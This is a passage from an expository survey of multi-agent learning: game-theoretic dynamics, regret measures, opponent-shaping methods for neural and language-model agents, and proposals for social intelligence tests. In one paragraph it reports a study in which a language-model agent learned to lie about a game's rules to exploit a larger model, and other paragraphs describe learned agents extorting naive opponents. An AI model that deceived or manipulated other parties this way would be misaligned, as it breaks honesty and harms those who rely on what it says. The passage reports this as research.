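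One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i earns aᵢ for playing heads against tails, 1 for playing tails against heads, and nothing if the two choices match. In equilibrium, player 1 has to keep player 3 indifferent between heads and tails, so player 1 plays heads with probability a₃/(1 + a₃), which depends on player 3's payoff and not on player 1's own.

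If every aᵢ is 1, all three players choose between their two actions with probability 0.5 in equilibrium. If player 1 alone shifts to 0.52, the players' probabilities are instead the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which a₃ is 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08. A rule that converges in that game must leave player 1 at 0.52. But player 1's rule cannot depend on a₃, so it must also leave player 1 there in the original game, where the equilibrium probability is 0.5.

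The same argument applies to every player, so no player's displacement directly affects that player's own adjustment. These direct effects are the diagonal entries of the matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium, so the diagonal entries are all zero. Their sum equals the sum of the growth rates of the possible disturbances, so the growth rates also add up to zero. The disturbances therefore can't all die out, because that would require every rate to have a negative real part.

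Several kinds of learning escape the theorem:

- Some uncoupled rules converge in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games such as matching pennies. A player in a zero-sum game can work out the other's payoffs from its own.
- Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players and nobody gains by departing from what the signal recommends.
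- Players can succeed by experimenting at random and remembering the past. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that remembering two rounds is enough to reach an equilibrium without randomised strategies, if the game has one.
- Rules with additional internal variables can stabilise any given equilibrium in randomised strategies. However, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves that each such rule fails in some other game.

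Random search can also be very slow. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that when each player has two actions, the number of rounds uncoupled players need to get within some fixed ε of equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players.

Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players do not know each other's payoffs either, yet their play approaches equilibrium. This does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, because the Bayesian players use the whole history of play and their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. They also approach an equilibrium of the repeated game, whereas Hart and Mas-Colell's players look for an equilibrium of a single round.

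### Regret against an opponent that reacts

Online learning, another branch of machine learning, does not assume that rewards are stationary or follow any probability law. The opponent may choose the rewards in the worst possible way. The learner aims only to do nearly as well as the best single action in hindsight, and the amount by which it falls short is called its regret. Many algorithms guarantee that average regret per round shrinks to zero, but how useful this guarantee is depends on whether the opponent reacts to the learner.

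An oblivious opponent fixes in advance the reward for each action in each round. An adaptive opponent's rewards can also depend on what the learner did earlier. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the usual measure loses much of its meaning in the adaptive case. If the learner plays x₁, x₂, … and rₜ is the reward in round t, the two measures are

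Ordinary regret = max over y of Σ ( rₜ(x₁…xₜ₋₁, y) − rₜ(x₁…xₜ) )

Policy regret = max over y of Σ ( rₜ(y…y, y) − rₜ(x₁…xₜ) )

Ordinary regret compares the learner with someone who plays y while the opponent keeps reacting to the learner's real actions. In policy regret, the opponent reacts to y instead. The two are equal if the opponent is oblivious. If the learner randomises, both are averages.

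They can disagree completely in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, with the same payoffs as before.

| Learner's actions | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The defector earns 5 once and then 1 in each of the other 99 rounds. Given that tit-for-tat defected in those rounds, cooperating would have earned less, so the defector has no ordinary regret. The cooperator has an ordinary regret of 200 because defecting would have earned 5 in every round if the opponent had kept cooperating anyway. An algorithm that minimises ordinary regret can therefore learn to provoke bad responses. Arora and colleagues describe such an algorithm as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

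They also prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. Any learner plays some action in the first round with probability p above zero. The opponent can assign a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner opened with that action, and 0 otherwise. The learner then loses p per later round on average, whereas playing any other action throughout would have incurred no loss, so its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero because its actions after the first round don't affect its loss. This is much like Hutter's heaven and hell example, in which one uninformed choice determines all later rewards.

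Low policy regret can be guaranteed if the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds. Arora and colleagues make an ordinary algorithm repeat each action for a batch of rounds, then give it only the average result. Against tit-for-tat with batches of 100, switching to defection earns an average of 1.04 per round and switching to cooperation earns 2.97, so the algorithm's feedback favors cooperation. If the algorithm's ordinary regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds T, its policy regret grows at most like T^(2/3), so its average policy regret per round still shrinks to zero. The method does not help against an opponent who responds to a single defection by defecting forever.

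### Anticipating the other player's next step

Batching lets a learner discover how an opponent reacts to its actions. If the opponent is also learning, the learner can also work out how its own behaviour will change what the opponent learns. This is called opponent shaping. Its best-known early method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

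A naive learner follows the slope of its reward as if the other player stood still. A LOLA learner assumes that the other is about to take a naive gradient step, and includes its own influence on that step in its calculation. In the matching pennies example, player 2's next step is −0.2x, so raising x by a small amount lowers that step by 0.2 times as much. Each unit of y is worth 4x to player 1. The influence therefore adds −0.2 × 4x = −0.8x to player 1's slope, which at a step size of 0.05 changes its adjustment by −0.04x. The same reasoning applies to player 2, and the updates become

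x′ = 0.96x + 0.2y

y′ = 0.96y − 0.2x

The squared distance from equilibrium now shrinks by about 3.8% a step, because 0.96² + 0.2² = 0.9616. After 50 steps, players who start 0.10 from equilibrium are about 0.04 away, whereas naive learners are 0.27 away. The new term adds the pull towards even play that naive learning lacks. To calculate this term, a player needs to know how the other's payoffs depend on both strategies, so LOLA is not uncoupled and Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not apply to it.

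Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of learners 50 times in repeated games where each player could respond to the previous round. With exact gradients, naive learners never settled at the equilibrium of matching pennies, while LOLA learners did so 98.8% of the time. The prisoner's dilemma gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Naive pairs averaged −1.98 per round and LOLA pairs −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, the LOLA learner received −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

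#### What if both players anticipate?

Two LOLA learners model each other incorrectly, because each assumes that the other is naive. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, describe the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each player expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This behaviour can even drive players away from outcomes at which ordinary gradient learning would be stable.

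A player could instead assume that the other uses LOLA, or that the other assumes this too, and so on. Willi and colleagues use a version of LOLA that also counts how the value of the other's step changes with the player's own strategy. In matching pennies, this doubles the x term, so player 1's adjustment is 0.2y − 0.08x. If player 1 assumes that player 2 does the same, its adjustment becomes 0.184y − 0.08x. Further rounds of this reasoning converge to about 0.185y − 0.074x. Each player's rule is then the right response to the rule the other actually uses, a property Willi and colleagues call consistency. With a step size above about 0.18, the adjustments never converge.

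Willi and colleagues' method, COLA, avoids the regress by training neural networks to satisfy both players' equations at once. It converges for a wider range of step sizes than LOLA and reaches nearly the best total payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though without learning tit-for-tat. But they prove that consistent rules can still drive players away from stable outcomes, so the false assumption about the other player does not fully explain this problem.

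### Shapers trained against naive learners

LOLA looks only one of the opponent's learning updates ahead. Later methods treat the opponent's whole course of learning as a single task. The learning agent, called the shaper, plays many episodes against an opponent that updates after each one, and learns which behaviour brings the most reward over the whole series. The shaper doesn't need a formula for the opponent's updates.

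Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The naive learner saw the last round's actions and updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after the opponent had completed five episodes.

| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Naive opponent |
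|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper reduced its cooperation, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then gradually stopped cooperating altogether. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, it led the opponent to the better of two equilibria. An ordinary learner given a summary of the current episode did not produce the same effect. But the opponents were weak, because they remembered only one round and learned as if the shaper's strategy were fixed.

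These shapers repeat the asymmetry between agent and environment at a higher level. The opponent learns, but by a fixed rule that the shaper can discover, and only the shaper anticipates how the other will learn. Problems appear when two shapers meet. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament where this happens. Scores in each game run from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best, and exclude matches between copies of the same entrant. M-FOS and SHAPER are shapers trained against naive learners, and DUOS is the paper's own method.

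| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and a driver gains by going straight only if the other swerves. M-FOS and SHAPER had learned to go straight because naive learners give way. They mostly crashed against DUOS, which did not give way. They also had the two lowest scores in Chicken against copies of themselves, as one would expect if each copy plays as though the other will adapt.

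DUOS is a learning rule that a neural network discovered by trial and error. After each match, the network takes the player's own experience as input, including the opponent's actions, and changes the player's policy. Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise reward over 100 matches. At first, 40% of the training was against copies of itself, 40% against naive learners, and the rest against players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. They then added opponents trained to exploit it. Once trained, the network does not need access to the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

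In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93% of rounds but exploited naive learners. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated 93% of the time and DUOS only 16%. When Lee and colleagues reran the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated only 14% of the time. DUOS therefore exploited the naive learner by changing its policy as the opponent learned. In the grid-based Coin Game, its rule was almost the same as ordinary gradient learning and did not shape the opponent's learning.

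### Agents that learn about each other during play

Weis and colleagues don't divide agents into shapers and naive learners. Their agents are small sequence models, neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players with randomly chosen strategies. It isn't told which kind of opponent it faces.

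Such an agent learns on two timescales. Within a game its network stays fixed, but it works out the opponent's habits from the history and adapts to them. Between games, training changes the network itself. Weis and colleagues tested separately how this leads to cooperation:

1. Agents trained only against the simple players learned to identify an opponent and find a best response within a single game.
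2. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to extort it, which means rewarding its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share.
3. Two extortionists trained against each other each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then, through training, across them.

In the full experiment, agents trained with either of two algorithms learned to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple opponents, or told the agents who they were facing, the agents ended up in mutual defection. An agent that already knows its opponent does not need to adapt during the game, so the opponent cannot influence it through that adaptation. One algorithm plans with a model that also predicts the agent's own actions, and is a practical approximation of the embedded Bayesian agent. The other is a standard algorithm called A2C, and some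 pairs trained with it later fell back into defection in the third test.

The evidence comes from small networks in one game. Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to large language models, which also adapt to what they read and train on diverse data. But diverse data alone may not be enough. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models from several families greedy in all three games they tested.

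They obtained better results with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that needs no model of the other's updates. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's average in the same situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the player's own advantage Aₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

Aₜ + βγ · ( Σ over k < t of γ^(t−k) · Aₖ ) · Bₜ

where Bₜ is the other player's advantage and β sets the strength of the new term. Suppose cooperating costs the player 1 and gains the other 3, and βγ is 0.5. If the player's past advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and training reinforces cooperation. If they add up to −2, the total is −4 and training discourages it. The player thus learns to help a partner when things have gone well and to punish one when they have not.

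In the hardest of the three games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Each player has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Each averages 50 per round if they always give all the coins to the winning hand, but only 27.5 if both always demand everything, because each then gets five coins.

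| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two models trained on the players' total reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Model trained on total reward, ordinary learner | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment model, ordinary learner | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment model, model trained on total reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

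Agents trained on total reward make the best partners but are also the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the gains from cooperation but lose little to greedy players. They also exploit unconditional cooperators somewhat.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the new agent learned to lie about the rules, for instance by insisting that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted proposals based on the lie. The agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment model found nothing to exploit and learned to cooperate.

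The method requires the other player's advantages during training, but not afterwards. It is also unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs ended in malformed text.

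## Does a measure of intelligence change when the test contains other agents?

In the coin-dividing game that Piche and colleagues used, a model's earnings depended heavily on its partner. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence treats each partner as part of a separate environment. Other agents therefore already affect the score, by an amount that depends on the weights of the environments that contain them.

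### How much do social environments count?

An environment whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits has a weight of 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301). The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so going from complete failure to perfect play there would raise an agent's score by no more than that weight. The possible gain is also tiny with smaller opponents. If the description of a learner such as SARSA takes 400 bits, any environment whose own description must include it has a weight of at most about 10^(−120).

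In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) argue that an environment drawn with these weights would almost never contain social interaction, at least for most choices of the reference machine that defines program length. They compare the result to testing intelligence for life on Mars. They point out that chimpanzees and human children do about equally well at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but that the children are better at dealing with others. A test without other agents would not detect this difference.

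A group of environments weighs more than any one of its members. Suppose the rules of a game take 60 bits and the opponent can be any program. The weights of all opponent programs add up to at most 1, so the group can weigh up to 2^(−60), or about 10^(−18), even though most of its members are very long. But the shortest opponents, such as one that always plays heads, account for most of that weight.

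Small weights affect AIXI much less than they affect the score. AIXI updates its weights, so it can recover from a tiny prior weight on the true environment, whereas the weights in the score stay fixed throughout the test.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, distinguishes the programs an agent uses to explain its observations from the programs that serve as environments in an intelligence test. Shorter explanations are better, but longer environment programs are harder, which is arguably a reason to give them more weight. With infinitely many environments, however, the weights must still approach zero, so a finite number of environments determines nearly all of the score. A lucky first move in a simple environment can therefore outweigh skill in many complicated ones.

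### Worlds that produce their own agents

A complicated agent can have a short description if a short program can produce it. Simple laws might generate a world in which agents evolve, and Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the program, not how long it runs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that some computable environments contain life, and that a few may contain intelligent life.

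Suppose the laws and starting state of such a world take 300 bits to specify, while the behaviour of one evolved inhabitant would take a billion bits to write out. To use the world as a test, the environment must also specify where the agent enters, what it observes and what earns it a reward. If that takes another 200 bits, the environment has a weight of 2^(−500), or about 10^(−150). This is very small, though far larger than the 2^(−1,000,000,000) it would have if its program had to list the inhabitant's behaviour.

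With these numbers, the counter-argument changes which social environments count the most, but social environments remain a negligible part of the score. The counter-argument would be stronger if someone found a much shorter program for a populated world. The time needed for agents to evolve also makes little difference. Levin's complexity measure, a computable alternative, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Under this measure, needing 2^100 steps to produce agents adds only 100 bits to a world's complexity.

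### Choosing different weights

A tester can give social environments more weight by changing the reference machine. Hibbard shows how to do this for any environment μ. The new machine produces μ when it reads the one-bit program "1". It produces nothing if the program starts with one to n zeros followed by a 1. If the program starts with n + 1 zeros, the new machine runs the rest as the old machine would. This gives μ a weight of 1/2 and all other environments a combined weight of less than 2^(−n). With n = 10, every agent's score is within 0.001 of half its value in μ.

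If μ is a world full of agents, the score depends almost entirely on how well the tested agent deals with the others, but only because the tester chose that world. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly say of their own proposal that some reference machine may well favour social environments as they want, but that finding it would be about as hard as defining the weights directly.

#### Equal weights and free lunches

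Giving every environment the same weight looks more neutral, but it requires a finite set of environments. Hibbard uses one on the grounds that the universe appears to hold at most 10^90 bits. Each environment is a finite-state machine, a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for every state and action. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight. Hibbard proves that if no machine ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

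Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1. For every machine that gives 1 for playing heads in a certain state, the set contains another that gives 0 there but is otherwise identical. An agent acts the same way in both until it reaches that state, and it never returns to the state to use what it learned there. The average reward across the two machines is 1/2, and the same is true at every step, whether the agent is AIXI or one that tosses coins. If the state came up twice, memory would help. An agent that repeated a winning action and switched after a losing one would win half the time on the first visit and three quarters of the time on the second.

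Hibbard argues that the physical universe never repeats a state, because some irreversible process is always happening. Weighting environments equally would therefore include huge numbers of social environments without measuring anything, since in most of them the past can't be used to predict the future. To avoid this, Hibbard describes environments in an ordinary numerical programming language, with upper and lower limits on program length.

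The best-known result of this kind, the no-free-lunch theorem of 1997, is that any two optimisation algorithms that never try the same point twice do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready, who proved the theorem, found an exception in self-play, which they described in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005). A player tests moves against possible replies and picks one move as its champion, and an opponent then answers with the reply that is worst for the player.

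Their smallest example has two moves, two replies to each, and payoffs of 1/2 or 1, which makes 16 possible games. Suppose the player has tried one reply to each move, and move 1 paid 1/2 while move 2 paid 1. Move 1 then guarantees only 1/2. Move 2 guarantees 1 if its untried reply also pays 1, and 1/2 otherwise, so its expected guarantee is 3/4. Over all 16 games, a player that picks the move with the better result has an average guarantee of 11/16. The average is 10/16 for a player that ignores its results and 9/16 for one that picks the move with the worse result.

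Training helps here because a bad reply found in training limits what the move can guarantee in every game consistent with the evidence. When the number of moves is large and equals both the number of replies to each move and the number of training games, testing every reply to a single move raises the average guarantee by about 37% over no training, while testing one reply to each move barely helps. In the small example, move 2 keeps its advantage of 1/4 even if the final opponent knows only a quarter of the payoffs.

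The exception depends on having a champion and a final opponent. Wolpert and Macready conclude that the theorem still holds for typical biological coevolution, where nobody picks a champion, as long as populations never return to exactly the same situation. A later paper, *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, treats as open the question of which other kinds of coevolution have free lunches.

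### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose filling test environments with agents that have done well in one another's company. They name the resulting distribution after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. It comes from a simplified kind of evolution:

1. Draw an environment μ with places for m agents, with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and fill each place with an agent π drawn with probability 2^(−K(π)). All agents have the same possible actions and observations.
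2. Let the agents interact. After each step, remove each agent with probability d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where R is its average reward so far, between −1 and 1, and δ and ε are small constants.
3. Put new agents in the empty places. With a small probability c, replace the environment as well but keep the agents, so that they don't specialise in one environment.

After i steps, each possible agent π has some probability qᵢ(π) of occupying a place. The Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i is then

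pᵢ(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = 2^(−K(μ)) · qᵢ(π₁) · … · qᵢ(πₘ)

How strongly this favours complex agents depends on where the newcomers come from. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, an agent with an average reward of 0.8 has a 1.1% chance of removal at each step and lasts about 91 steps, while one with an average of −0.2 has a 6.1% chance and lasts about 16. If newcomers always come from the original simplicity prior, lasting longer makes the better agent only 5.5 times as common for the same arrival rate. If its program were 20 bits longer than the other agent's, it would arrive about a million times less often and so would stay rare.

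Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also allow newcomers to be drawn from the current distribution of agents, so agents that last longer supply more of the newcomers too. If the average rewards stayed the same, the odds on the better agent would grow by about 5% a step and make up for the 20 bits in fewer than 300 steps. The process has no mutation or inheritance, so this second rule largely takes the place of reproduction.

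The distribution is hard to use because K is uncomputable and the tester has to choose m, i, c and the removal rule. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest approximating it by artificial selection. A tester would start with a group of agents, keep mostly the best performers, add some new ones, and use the survivors as the other agents in the next test. This also addresses a circular problem, since nobody can tell how hard a social test is without knowing how intelligent the other agents are.

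### Six agents in nine cells

Earlier tests based on universal intelligence had given humans and simple learning programs similar scores, and one suspected reason was that the tests contained hardly any social behaviour. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) therefore examined what happens to scores when several agents take a test together.

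The task takes place on nine cells connected by one-way paths. Two special characters, Good and Evil, move in a repeating pattern and leave rewards behind, positive for Good and negative for Evil. A reward halves at each step until an agent enters the cell and collects it, and agents in the same cell share it. An agent's score is its average reward, and each result covers 100 randomly generated environments.

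Six agents took the test. An "oracle" had access to Good's next location, a follower moved to Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell, and a third agent moved at random. The other three were Q-learning and two related algorithms, SARSA and QV-learning, all of which keep tables of estimated rewards.

| Agents present | Scores |
|---|---|
| Each agent alone | Follower slightly above 0.5, random agent 0, learners close to the follower only after 10,000 steps |
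| All six, competing | Oracle and follower lower than alone, learners no better than the random agent, random agent below 0 |
| Three learners and the random agent | Learners below 0.02 after 10,000 steps |
| Three learners only | Q-learning and SARSA near 0.2 and QV-learning around 0.1 after 100,000 steps |

The random agent's score fell below zero, even though the agent itself had not changed, because the other agents collected most of the positive rewards and left the negative ones.

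The learners did just as badly without the oracle and the follower, so strong competitors were not the main reason they failed. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the size of the learners' tables. A learner has to estimate rewards separately for each arrangement of the agents. A learner, Good and Evil can occupy nine cells in at most 9³ = 729 ways, but five more agents raise the limit to 9⁸, or about 43 million. Even with only two other agents, the learners needed more than 100,000 steps to estimate rewards accurately.

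In the cooperative tests, every agent received the group's average reward. The three learners scored lower than in competition when the random agent was present, because each learner's reward also depended on the other agents' moves. Without the random agent, they scored slightly higher than in competition, and SARSA improved the most. When two Q-learning agents competed as a team against two SARSA agents, one member of each team typically scored about 0.13 and the other close to 0.

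Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that adding even unintelligent agents makes a test much harder, so testers may not need many generations of evolved agents. But the experiment is weak evidence about social intelligence. Adding objects that moved at random would also have enlarged the tables, and a learner could fail for that reason even if it could understand other agents. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues expected humans to cope much better with other agents, but did not test humans.

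### What should a social test contain?

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, define social intelligence as an average over three things that the tester chooses and weights:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) Σ w(i) Σ w(l) · R(π, μ, i, l)

Here R is the expected average reward of agent π in environment μ when π plays in position i and the line-up l fills the other positions. Universal intelligence has only the first sum, and treats any other agents as part of μ.

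An environment with several agents is not necessarily social. If two agents solve separate mazes and receive the average of their rewards, their scores are linked but neither can affect what the other does. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore measure whether changing the other agents alters an agent's actions and rewards, and whether the agent gains from anticipating others. In a contest, they estimate this gain by comparing the agent's reward against a purposeful opponent with its reward against a random one.

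A good social test should also distinguish between agents, and how well it does so depends heavily on the line-up of agents. In a chase where three predators have six moves to catch one prey, some line-ups give every tested agent the same result. Predators that coordinate well always catch the prey, so the game cannot distinguish between agents above that level. Robot football leaves more room for skill, but it also tests whether a robot can predict the path of a ball.

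Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, add that a test should quickly produce a score that stays nearly the same when the test is repeated. More matches make a score more reliable but take longer. A match wastes time when one side is so much weaker that nothing the tested agent does changes its reward.

### Scores that depend on the opponents

In a social test, an agent's score depends on how other agents perform, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. The results can also make a consistent ranking impossible. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no order of the three agrees with all the results. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo note that football leagues produce similar patterns.

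Testers often turn match results into ratings, as the Elo system does in chess. Elo ratings predict that a player rated R₁ will beat a player rated R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Suppose that A, B and C always get the results above. If each pair plays equally often, all three have the same rating, so the ratings predict even odds for every match, although each result is certain. If A and B play eight matches while the other pairs play one each, the best-fitting ratings put A about 390 points above B, with C halfway between. These ratings give A a 76% chance of beating C, although A always loses to C. The differences in rating come from how often each pair plays, not from the players' abilities.

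Ratings are attractive partly because they do not require an agreed definition of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, observes that no definition has wide support and that most are impractical to test. But a rating from play is a poor measure of the players' absolute skill. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament, a score of 1.00 in a game meant only that no other entrant had done better, so a stronger newcomer would lower the previous best player's score.

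Piche and colleagues' 2025 results show how much a language model's performance can depend on the other agents in the test. The table below shows what each of three models would earn in different populations, calculated from the average rewards they reported for the coin-dividing game.

| Partners | Ordinary learner | Model trained on total reward | Advantage Alignment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary learners | **27.5** | 17.5 | 26.2 |
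| One third of each kind | 36.0 | 34.8 | **37.6** |
| 70% trained on total reward, 30% Advantage Alignment | 44.4 | **46.1** | 43.9 |

Each model comes first in one of the populations, although none has changed. Direct matches put the models in a consistent order: the ordinary learner earns more than both others, and the Advantage Alignment model earns more than the one trained on total reward. A rating that counted only who earned more in each match would therefore put the ordinary learner first. Yet two ordinary learners earn much less when they meet than two copies of either other model do.

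## Can a model start without a given agent, environment and goal?

A tester who puts agents into different populations has still decided in advance who the agents are and what counts as winning. Weinbaum and Veitas object to this too, arguing that general intelligence begins before there is a problem to solve, while goals and the boundary between an agent and its surroundings are still forming. Universal intelligence cannot describe this stage because it scores agents by their rewards, and there is not yet an agent or a reward.

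Weinbaum and Veitas reject the possible repair of giving the agent a "universal goal" that covers all goals. They call this absurd because any action that serves some goals defeats others. In matching pennies, a choice that helps a player who wants to match hurts a player who wants to differ. That is true of a single choice, but a learner can find out from its rewards which goal it has and then do well at either. Legg and Hutter's list already works this way, since it contains environments that differ only in what they reward, but it doesn't cover an agent that starts without any reward.

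### Open-ended intelligence

Weinbaum and Veitas describe intelligence as a process that produces agents, rather than an ability that agents have. They call this process open-ended intelligence, and their main example is evolution. An organism solves problems such as catching its prey, but those problems did not exist in that form before the organism did.

They take the idea of individuation, the process by which a distinct thing takes shape, from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. They illustrate it with two people arguing. What the two come to agree on becomes a stable part of their relationship, while their remaining disagreements drive further change. In ordinary models of self-organisation, a system settles into one of the states the modeller defined beforehand, whereas in individuation the number of variables and the relations between them can also change.

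Weinbaum and Veitas use "sense-making" to mean drawing distinctions, such as those between objects or between a self and its surroundings. They hold that this process comes first and the subject emerges from it, even though sense-making seems to need someone to do it.

Coordination turns separate parts into a new individual. In a group of people with several languages, for instance, each person soon talks mostly to those who share a language. Parts can also limit one another's behaviour until they fit together, provided the influence is mutual. The resulting groups can become parts of larger groups, as cells do in organisms and organisms in societies.

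For boundaries, Weinbaum and Veitas offer a formula. It compares how much the members of a group X share with one another to how much the group shares with everything else:

Cluster index = ( Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X) ) / I(X; rest)

Here H is uncertainty in bits, and I is mutual information. Suppose that A, B and C each show heads or tails equally often, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 60% of the time regardless of A. A and B share 0.53 bits with each other and only 0.03 bits with C, so their index is about 18. The other two pairs have an index below 0.1, so any boundary that forms will be around A and B.

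The theory explains, in outline, how stable individuals could arise from parts with no common purpose. It also allows an individual to gradually replace its parts until little of the original remains. AIXI does not allow this because its policy and interface are fixed.

Weinbaum and Veitas say much less about intelligence itself. They write the intelligence of a population as a function of how integrated it is and how many distinct behaviours it has, but they do not specify the function. Their account of distinct behaviours is also inconsistent. They say that completely independent agents have the most, but their formula adds up mutual information, which is zero for independent agents. They acknowledge that they have no adequate measure and no simulation.

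Weinbaum and Veitas's examples also take something as given. In their example of an argument, each of the two people wants from the outset to persuade the other. To show how values form, they describe a market in which haggling settles the price of a good, but the buyers and sellers already have interests when they arrive. Even the cluster index requires a list of parts and a probability for each combination of their states.

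### Lewontin's two pairs of equations

Biologists have debated a similar asymmetry, and they have written it down more precisely. In 1983, Richard Lewontin contrasted two ways to describe an organism O and its environment E. In the picture that Lewontin attributed to standard evolutionary theory, the organism responds to the environment, while the environment follows its own course:

dO/dt = f(O, E)  and  dE/dt = g(E)

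In Lewontin's corrected picture, each changes as a function of both:

dO/dt = f(O, E)  and  dE/dt = g(O, E)

AIXI's model already resembles the corrected pair, because the percepts depend on the agent's earlier actions.

Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021), in *The dual landscape model of adaptation and niche construction*, turn Lewontin's scheme into a model that one can calculate with. One of their cases is a pathogen of type P that spreads among hosts whose immune systems remember type E. The pathogen does better the further P is from E, and the hosts' immune memory moves towards P. With all the constants set to 1, the equations are

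dP/dt = 2(P − E) · e^(−(P − E)²)

dE/dt = 2(P − E) · e^(−(P − E)²)

P and E move at the same speed, so the gap between them never changes. If the gap is 1, both move 0.74 units per unit of time, and the pathogen's fitness stays at 0.63 of its maximum. The pathogen keeps improving against the current immune memory but never gets ahead. Biologists often picture this as climbing a hill that gives way underfoot. Tanaka and colleagues replace the moving hill with two fixed surfaces, each a function of both P and E.

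Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, object to both pairs of equations. They consider the first pair a caricature of standard theory, since Darwin wrote a book about how earthworms shape the soil they live in. They argue that the second pair hides a remaining difference between organisms and environments. Natural selection tends to change organisms in ways that increase their fitness, but nothing systematically changes the environment to suit the organisms. If people filled a landscape with dams, beavers would fit it less well, because their ability to build dams would become useless.

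In a formal model of intelligence, a modeller can make every detail of the environment depend on the agent and still give only the agent a goal, so mutual influence does not make the agent and the environment alike.

### An environment that keeps a record of the agent

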